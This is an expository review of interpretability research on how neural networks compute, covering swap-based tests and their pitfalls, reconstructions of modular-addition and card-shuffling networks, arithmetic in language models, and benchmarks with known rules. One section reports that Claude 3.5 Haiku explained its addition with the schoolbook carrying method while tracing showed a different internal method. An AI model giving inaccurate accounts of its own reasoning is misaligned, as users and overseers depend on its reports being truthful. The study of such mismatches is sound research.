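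With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been swapped. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network carries x along d, but the swap used the difference in the first unit to turn on the second, which is never active on a real input.

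Makelov and colleagues suggest checking the result by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later computation, then repeating the swap with what remains. If the effect is much weaker, the original result was probably an illusion.

Wu and colleagues reply that "illusion" is the wrong word and that the check can reject a correct explanation. When they apply the check to the third unit, which actually carries x, the output after the swap drops from 5 to 1.8. They argue more generally that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation will often include some of that variation.

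Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the figure of 1.8 depends on the fact that Wu and colleagues do not stretch it back to length 1 in this calculation. Without stretching, the suspicious direction d gives 2.6, so it does better on the check than the correct one. With stretching, both give 5 and pass. Either way, the check can't identify the bad direction in this network, which supports the reply.

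Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models was weak. In the MLP layers of GPT-2, where Makelov and colleagues reported illusions, the swaps made the model give the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time. The effect looked larger because Makelov and colleagues measured how much the model's preference for one name over the other changed. If the model's probability for one of the two names falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, that preference has halved, but the model still gives the same answer.

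A dormant pathway, one that only the experimenter's intervention activates, is misleading evidence about which rule the model used on a task. Wu and colleagues would still find a confirmed dormant pathway interesting as a fact about the network's hidden causal structure, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know everything the network could do.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a different safeguard, comparing each learned swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. The whole swap involves no training, so its effect must come from the network. In the movie-review example, swapping one learned direction of the last activation before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire review.

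Swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it, because the effects of parts at right angles to each other approximately add up to the total effect, and some of them can be negative. In the three-unit network, the swap along d raises the output by 4, a swap along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and a swap of the third unit raises it by 4, which adds up to the true change of 4. A search that rewards larger effects will tend to choose directions whose effects the rest of the activation normally cancels.

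Swapping a learned direction often seems to have an effect even where swapping the whole activation does not. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places where swapping the whole activation had no clear effect, and at 4,300 of them, swapping a direction learned in the usual way did. When they instead trained the search to match the effect of the whole swap, most of the excess effect disappeared. They recommend that researchers report both effects and not treat the effect of a learned swap as evidence that the network uses a place where the whole swap does nothing.

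The comparison is easiest to use when the algorithm predicts the answer the model would give to the source input, and harder when it predicts a third answer. In the toy task, swapping the whole activation at the end of the list might give 8, while correctly swapping m gives 5.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, so it can find a variable only if the network encodes that variable along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not include this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function, it can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

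The theorem has five assumptions, none of which concerns how the network solves the task. It assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer can still produce every possible output, that the network has enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task.

The toy task shows roughly why the result holds. If each of the 1,000 lists produces its own activation, a flexible enough map can label every activation with the larger of the first two numbers, even if the network never computes that number. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into an activation, and it can return one that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map itself is then implementing the algorithm, like a very large lookup table.

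Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John to test an algorithm that first decides in which order the names recur. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights almost perfectly, although these models could not do the task. For a 410-million-parameter model, the match with a non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even long before the model learned the task. With rotations, the match came close to perfect only once training had finished.

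The theorem may describe an extreme form of overfitting, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. Testing on new inputs is therefore essential, but it isn't enough, because their random networks scored high even on swaps held back from training. A more direct check is to run the same search on a network with random weights, or on one that can't do the task. If the score is still high, then a high score for the trained network is only weak evidence of how that network solves the task.

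Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though there are clear cases in small recurrent networks. This is a practical reason to prefer linear maps, but the lack of known cases in large models may be partly because most searches have looked only for linear representations.

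Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) started with a rule that no competent model of English follows: use a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman". A language model has one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping in a feminine subject makes the model prefer "are", even though the model doesn't use the subject's gender to choose the verb. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

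Both directions can be active on ordinary inputs, unlike the dormant unit in the three-unit network, so looking for activity that never normally occurs may not expose the problem. Linear maps can provably produce parasite features whenever two such directions exist and separate the inputs clearly enough. Rotations can do so too, under stricter conditions.

The second example concerns a more believable algorithm. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to more than 9, so a schoolchild carries one, while 18 + 11 = 29 needs no carry. If a model stores whether to carry as a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. A slightly more flexible linear map found it.

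Sutter, Yao and colleagues examined the two dimensions that the map had found. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. For a real variable, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, the two corresponding directions lined up. When they deleted both dimensions from the activation, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. That is strong evidence that the model does not use this version of the carry, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The model may also represent the carry elsewhere.

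The same kind of map could use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense as a step in addition. This suggests running a control for any learned swap by repeating the search with an algorithm that has the same form but can't be right. If the false algorithm also scores well, the score is weak evidence for the plausible one.

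## Reconstructions of the whole algorithm

A swap tests one or two variables of a proposed algorithm, and a false algorithm can pass. Some researchers have tried to reduce this risk by explaining an entire network, from the inputs to the answer. They mostly study single-layer networks on tasks with so few possible inputs that they can try them all. They therefore know which rule the network follows, and have to find out which algorithm computes it.

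### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on sums that wrap around at 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon memorised these but still failed on the rest, and it got nearly all of the other sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy *grokking*.

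The trained network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

On an ordinary clock face each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87 for the first angle, and 0 and 1 for the second. The identities give 0.87 and 0.5 for the sum, which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

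score of c = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network widens this gap by adding up scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. An answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles count equally, the best wrong answer averages only about 0.52.

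Nanda and colleagues give several kinds of evidence for this account, known as the *clock* algorithm. The score formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely follow simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single circle, and replacing them with those formulas did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any of the five circles from the outputs made the network worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. This last result is especially strong evidence because removing any other method the network relied on should have increased the loss.

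The reconstruction also showed that the clock was already forming in the weights between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still failed on sums it had not seen. Tests on new inputs would have missed this. Accuracy on unseen sums rose only later, as training removed the memorised answers. A network can therefore contain much of the mechanism for a rule while its answers suggest that it has only memorised examples.

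### A second algorithm with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to a network can lead it to learn a different algorithm from the same data. It also starts with numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15° from the centre, half the angle of the right answer. The midpoint of 11 and 2 lies at 15° as well, and that of 6 and 7 at 195°, on the other side of the same line through the centre. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this line. The network only has to work out which line a midpoint is nearest to, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. The scores are now

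score of c = |cos(half the difference between the angles of a and b)| × cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

The extra factor is the same for every possible answer, so the right answer still ranks first unless the factor is zero. But the factor makes the right answer's lead much smaller for some sums than for others.

| Sum (mod 12) | Clock: score of right answer | Pizza: score of right answer |
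|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The last sum fails because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Zhong and colleagues used sums that wrap around at 59, an odd number, so no two numbers were exactly opposite. Their networks also combined several circles, so sums that one circle handled poorly could be solved using the others. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and three circles together did so for 91.4%.

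The complete networks of both kinds were always right, so the two algorithms could be told apart by the networks' scores but not by their answers. In the pizza network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs, while in the clock network it hardly did. When the researchers kept only one circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs. The clock formula explained 75%, which is high enough that a researcher who knew only about the clock might have accepted it as a reasonable fit.

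Which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much it could use attention. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, and attention makes that easy. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

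### Three accounts of shuffling cards

Clock addition forms a *group*, a set of operations in which doing any two in turn has the same effect as some operation in the set, and each operation has one that undoes it. The 120 ways of reordering five cards also form a group. Three teams trained networks with one hidden layer to take two reorderings and output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. The networks learned to do this almost perfectly, but the teams disagreed about how the networks did it.

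*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the networks in terms of *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each reordering, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. A simple one assigns 1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

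In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs, and deleting the rest did not hurt the network's performance. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the product of the larger matrices, the network did worse than guessing. But they did not show in detail how the neurons carried out the multiplication.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the simple case of 1 and −1. They explain the network's algorithm using *cosets*. A *subgroup* is a group inside a larger one, such as the 24 reorderings that leave the first card in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same extra reordering gives a coset, such as the 24 reorderings that move the first card to fifth place.

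Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two reorderings together move a card from place 5 to place 1. The first reordering moves the card from place 5 to some place j, and the second moves whatever is in some place k to place 1. The card ends up in place 1 only if j and k are the same. In an example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron adds one number that depends on j to another that depends on k:

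| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is 0 exactly when j equals k. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of starting place and final place hold is enough to identify the reordering. So the network can get the answer from many such checks without multiplying any matrices.

Nearly all the neurons did give almost constant values within the cosets of some subgroup, which the representation account does not predict. Stander and colleagues also tested their account by altering the networks. A neuron in these networks outputs 0 whenever its total is negative, so its output is the same for a negative total as for a total of 0. If the coset account is right, replacing this step with the absolute value should help, and doing so cut the average loss from about 2 millionths to less than a trillionth.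 As the account also predicts, reversing the sign of the numbers for one input reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing it for both inputs left accuracy at 100%.

Stander and colleagues could also explain much of the earlier evidence. The number of cosets that two reorderings share correlates with the result of comparing their matrices, so a network that counts shared cosets will look as if it compares matrices.

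### From explanations to proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both earlier teams had described real properties of single neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. (This is not the team that replied to Makelov and colleagues about dormant pathways.) They found that the matrices in the main representation only rearrange a set of five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card. Each neuron uses one pair of vectors from such a set. They proved that a neuron's response to an input has this structure exactly when it has both properties that the earlier teams had noticed.

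They then compared the explanations by turning them into proofs of accuracy. For each network, a program builds an idealised version that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer leads the highest-scoring wrong one. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

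Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy, so the proof is only worthwhile if it takes less work. A good explanation reduces the work by letting the program treat many inputs alike. For the new account, checking the idealised network takes a single run, and the whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for each of 100 networks trained to reorder five cards. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found two ways in which a network could depart from their account, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs. The average for the 55 networks without these departures was 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is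 already 50.4%, the proofs for the other 45 must have guaranteed almost nothing. The 91.7% probably makes the account look slightly better than it is, because the researchers identified the departures after seeing which proofs had failed.

The 0% does not show that the coset account is false. The account does not specify, for instance, how large a neuron's total should be when j and k differ, and the proof has to assume the worst about anything left open. Wu and colleagues also accept that they may have translated the account into a proof too pessimistically. But they also found a weakness in the evidence for it. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network to which the coset account could not apply, the results still appeared to support it.

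They conclude that the two methods complement each other. An alteration that has the wrong effect is strong evidence against an explanation, while one that has the expected effect is weaker evidence for it. A proof that gives a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed proof is only weak evidence against it.

Later work looks for simple accounts that cover more networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) seeks one abstract description of the many circuits that researchers have found for clock addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) deals with modular multiplication, for which earlier studies had found every possible frequency and suspected a less interpretable algorithm. They found so many because they used frequencies that suit addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written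 as a power of the same base. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵. Exponents wrap around at 4 here, so this is the same as 2¹, and 12 does leave a remainder of 2. When the researchers analysed the networks in terms of exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and the networks were adding the exponents much as a clock network adds numbers. A network may therefore seem to have no simple algorithm because of how researchers describe it.

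### How language models add

Researchers have not explained any large language model this completely, but several teams have studied how such models add short numbers. All of this work concerns a skill the models learned through extensive training, rather than a rule they had just inferred.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. A small share of the MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 200 and 290, a result that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, or two equal inputs. A few of these patterns together can determine the answer, though none is enough alone. For 347 + 231, "between 570 and 579" and "ends in 8" leave only 578. Removing these neurons severely damages a model's arithmetic but has much less effect on many of its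 other abilities.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that language models add using the clock algorithm. The three models they studied represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily in one direction. In the model they describe in most detail, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two inputs into a helix for their sum, and later layers convert this into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the sum's helix as compelling evidence for the clock. That conclusion seems premature, because the pizza algorithm also produces a point at the angle of the sum, though nearer the centre for some pairs of inputs. Checking whether the models' scores depend on the difference between the two inputs, as Zhong and colleagues did with their own models, would be a better test.

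*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. This is surprising in the Llama models, which read and write a number like 578 as a single token and so never have to handle its digits separately. The researchers tested the groups with swaps like those in the toy task. While a model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are independent, the model should answer 573.

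| Share of swaps that changed only the intended digit (addition) | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

An answer of 573, which is right for neither sum, suggests that the model processes digits at least partly separately. But many of the swaps failed, especially in the largest model, and the table shows results only for whichever way of choosing the neurons worked best. The groups are also large, with about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B belonging to one of them. The results are good evidence of partly separate digit processing, but they are far from a full reconstruction of the algorithm.

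These sums involved no carrying. Baeumel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B by swapping in the units activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries one into the tens. This mostly moved the model towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. On their own, the digit groups would add like Smith, who always forgets to carry. Some other part of the model must therefore handle carrying, but it is not clear which. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a carry in a similar model, but that model hardly needed it.

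Some of these accounts may describe the same neurons. Baeumel and colleagues point out that a neuron for results from 900 to 999 is also a neuron for a hundreds digit of 9, and one for even results depends only on the units digit. In a small, informal check of the neurons most closely tied to each digit, they found that many had patterns like Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, usually ones that suited the digit.

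### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model may get a sum right when it appears as an equation but wrong when it appears in a story. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether Llama-3-8B uses different neurons in the two cases. They identified the late-layer neurons that mattered most for sums written in symbols, in words and in Python code, and kept those on all three lists. Disabling these shared neurons quickly destroyed the model's arithmetic. When the researchers instead disabled all the other late MLP neurons, leaving a few hundred shared neurons active per layer was enough for nearly normal addition and subtraction. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact, so the shared neurons perform only the last part of the computation.

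The researchers then took arithmetic problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

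The conclusion may be right, but the copied activations could have contained the answer. The neurons came from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could read the answer from layer 19 onwards. Copying activations from a different sum would not be a sufficient control, since they would contain the wrong answer. Copying only the neurons from layers before 19 would be more informative.

It is also unclear how far the shared neurons do the same job in each format. The researchers labelled each neuron with the heuristics it seemed to follow. On average, only 30.6% had exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped a good deal more than chance would predict.

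### Claude's account of its own addition

For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a reconstruction can be compared directly with the model's own explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model added 36 and 59. Baeumel and colleagues summarise the result as two separate paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that finds its last digit. The last digits are 6 and 9, so the sum ends in 5. Only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so an estimate of 88 to 97 leaves only 95.

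When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. Both methods compute ordinary addition, so only examining the model's internal computation could show that its explanation was wrong. The model probably learned the explanation from the many written descriptions of this method, and learned separately how to add quickly.

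The explanation correctly describes how to add, but not how the model produced this answer. The model might well have used the described method if it had written out its working. Someone asking which rule the model follows would be right to conclude "ordinary addition" either way. The mistake matters more for predicting errors, because a slightly inaccurate estimate would make the answer wrong by exactly ten, with the correct last digit.

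### 45,000 explanations of one small network

Even in a tiny network, many different reconstructions can pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

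The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and 85 of these parts computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to match the activations in each circuit by labeling its neurons as logical steps, such as AND or OR. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching the network for places where swaps always had the effect one of them predicted. They found 159 places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So for this network, a perfect score did not identify the algorithm or its location in the network.

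Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one, and fewer than 2% of the networks had a single perfect match between an algorithm and a place. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. In a bigger network that distinguished pictures of the digits 0 and 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

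Some of these explanations conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a neuron's activation is the number of inputs that are 1, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who has to label it as a two-valued step would call it an OR if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and an AND if it is between 1 and 2. Both labels fit because the neuron counts the ones. Wu and colleagues resolved much of the dispute over shuffled cards similarly, with a more detailed description that accounted for both earlier ones. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so there are very few cases where an explanation could be wrong.

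This can't account for all of the results, since many of the explanations put the same algorithm in different neurons. The test for circuits contributes to the problem because it runs part of a network alone. A part that computes XOR this way could do the job, but the complete network may rely on a different part.

One response that Méloux and colleagues consider is to accept that there may be no unique explanation, and to value an explanation for what it allows people to predict or control. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Another response is to prefer the explanation with the fewest parts, but the researchers found that this does not single one out either, and it would be odd to reject an explanation because it has one extra neuron. They think it more promising to require an explanation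 to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out, or to combine several kinds of test.

The results show that passing the standard tests is not enough to identify an algorithm. They matter less to someone who only wants to know the rule, because all 45,543 labelled circuits compute XOR. Some reconstructions are also less arbitrary than others. Nanda and colleagues checked that the network still worked after they removed everything their clock explanation left out, and Wu and colleagues' proofs had to account for every difference between the explanation and the real network. Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms, which give identical answers, because only the pizza algorithm predicts weak scores for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. All three checks need an explanation precise enough to calculate with, and most current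 accounts of arithmetic in large language models are not that precise.

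## Trials of the tools on models whose rule is known

A probe, a swap or a description can give a clear but wrong answer. With an ordinary language model, researchers have little to check that answer against, because nobody knows how the model works. They therefore also try their tools on models where they know at least part of the answer.

### Three ways to know the answer

The most direct way to get a model whose rule is known is to write the algorithm first. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The researcher then knows what every part of the network does. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a tool that works on them may fail on a trained model.

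InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, trains its networks, which makes them more like real models. The training rewards a network for giving the right answers and for responding to swaps as a chosen algorithm predicts. It also penalises the network if swapping anything outside the chosen circuit changes the answer.

The third way is to train a network on data that fit two rules, and find out afterwards, with separating inputs, which one it learned. Here the network develops its own mechanism, as a language model does. The researcher knows only the rule and not the algorithm, so this tests whether a tool can predict the rule. (Deliège and colleagues' grid tasks with 15 known rules did a similar job for task vectors.)

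### Counting or nesting brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, took the third way. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

counting: there are as many closing brackets as opening ones
nesting: the counts are equal, and at no point have more brackets closed than opened

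Both rules fit the label on every labelled string. They would give different labels to the string `())(`, which has two brackets of each kind but has two closing brackets and only one opening bracket among its first three.

Every network correctly answered at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind. On 1,000 separating strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time. Another 28 gave the nesting answer at least 90% of the time, but only three always did. By Li and colleagues' own figures, about 130 of the 180 networks with two or three layers gave the nesting answer on between 10% and 90% of the strings. Many networks therefore applied neither rule consistently, although Li and colleagues describe them as forming clusters, one for each rule.

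Another 18 networks, all with a single layer, answered the separating strings by a third rule, "true if the first bracket is an opening one". This rule doesn't fit the training data, where it would be right only about 75% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A tester who listed only rules that fit the training data would have missed this rule.

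### A sign that predicts the rule but works against it

Li and colleagues next looked for signs of the rule inside the networks, using only familiar strings. At the end of each string, they recorded how much weight each attention head gave to every earlier position. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point from all the others, by giving them either more or less weight. They counted a head as a sign of nesting if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

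Among the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% gave the nesting answer on most separating strings. Of all the networks that gave that answer on most of these strings, 68% had such a head. The 96% is less impressive because two-layer networks tended towards nesting anyway.

Li and colleagues therefore also measured how often the sign ranked a network that followed nesting above one that did not, where guessing would score 0.5. On networks held back from the analysis, the heads scored 0.85, while the network's size and training settings alone scored 0.95. But for combinations of depth and training settings that the predictor had never seen, the score from size and settings fell to 0.54, while the heads still scored 0.73. Five general statistics about attention that ignored nesting scored 0.75. The networks' internals predicted the rule, but predicting it did not depend on understanding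 what the heads were doing.

To test whether the heads caused the nesting answers, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. The effect depended on which positions a head had attended to more in the separating strings. In networks where a head had attended more to the positions with too many closing brackets, nesting answers became less common, as one would expect if the head helped to apply the rule. In networks where a head had attended more to the other positions, nesting answers became more common, so those heads had been reducing nesting answers even though they were just as good a sign of nesting.

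This can happen if the training that leads a network to nesting tends to produce these heads as a side effect. Li and colleagues also consider that the heads may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, the heads are evidence of which rule the network follows, but not of how it computes that rule. Tests on familiar strings would not have revealed this, because the change lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6% on average.

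The same study includes a second test, on 79 language models that turned statements into questions. The right rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "The dog that doesn't bark does bite" becomes "Does the dog that doesn't bark bite?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't the dog that bark does bite?" Both rules fit the training sentences. The study treated an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary as a sign of the right rule. It found such a head in 59 models and reports a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. These figures imply that about 45 of the 53 models that favoured the right rule had the head, but so did about 14 of the other 26 (54%), which makes it a weak sign for any single model. Disabling these heads made almost no difference to the answers.

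### Strong induction heads that matter less

A well-known pattern may not cause the behaviour that researchers associate with it. For example, *induction heads* continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier in the prompt and A appears again, they make B more likely. Earlier work linked them to learning from examples in a prompt, but finding strong induction heads in a model does not show that the model uses them to pick up a new rule.

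Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary text alone and others on text mixed with snippets made of random tokens followed by a copy of those tokens. They used the same amount of computation to train models of the same size.

The snippets reliably made induction heads more active, but they did not consistently improve learning from examples. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best billion-parameter model with snippets scored 24.3 and the one without scored 24.2, although scores this low leave little room for a difference. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text did best.

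Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer that showed the pattern most strongly. This hurt learning from examples more than removing random heads did, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained on ordinary text, even though other models had more induction activity. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets spread copying over more heads, some of them redundant. If so, removing 2% of heads understates how much the models trained with snippets use copying overall, but the strength of the pattern is still a poor guide to how much a model depends on it.

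### A benchmark for circuits and variables

Researchers often test a new tool on tasks and measures they chose themselves, which makes tools hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets common tests for finding the circuit behind a behaviour and for finding where a model stores a given variable. Its tasks include the sentences about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, school science questions and facts about cities.

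For circuits, the benchmark replaces everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from a contrasting input. If m is the model's preference between the two answers, then

share recovered = (m with the circuit − m with nothing kept) ÷ (m of the whole model − m with nothing kept)

A share of 1 means the circuit behaves like the whole model. One of the benchmark's scores is the average distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

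Computing this score doesn't require knowing the true circuit. To test methods against a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues trained a model as in InterpBench and measured how often each method ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Random rankings scored 0.44. The best method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, scored 0.81. The method that replaces each connection in turn and measures the exact effect scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time can miss how they work together.

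The two scores can also rank methods differently. On GPT-2, one gradient method did much better with contrasting inputs (a distance of 0.03) than with average activations (0.29). On the known circuit, it did slightly better with average activations (0.78 against 0.73). This is only one known circuit, but it suggests that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well without being the best match to the true one.

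For variables, the benchmark uses swaps and counts how often the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The table shows results for the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to describe each activation using a few features from a large set.

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the right option | Country of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
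| Directions learned by alignment search | 91% | 64% | 65% |
| Selected numbers in the activation | 73% | 59% | 58% |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 65% | 57% | 55% |
| The whole activation | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Best entry in a later competition | 94% | 79% | 65% |

Alignment search did best, which is unsurprising because it is the only original method that uses the algorithm's predictions to build its directions. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw activation values.

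However, only one of the benchmark's models, the InterpBench-style one, has a known mechanism. For the others, the variables are the researchers' hypotheses. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a low score for the carry could mean either that the tools failed or that Llama has no such variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues' result makes the second explanation more plausible, since the Llama model they studied hardly needed the carry they found in it.

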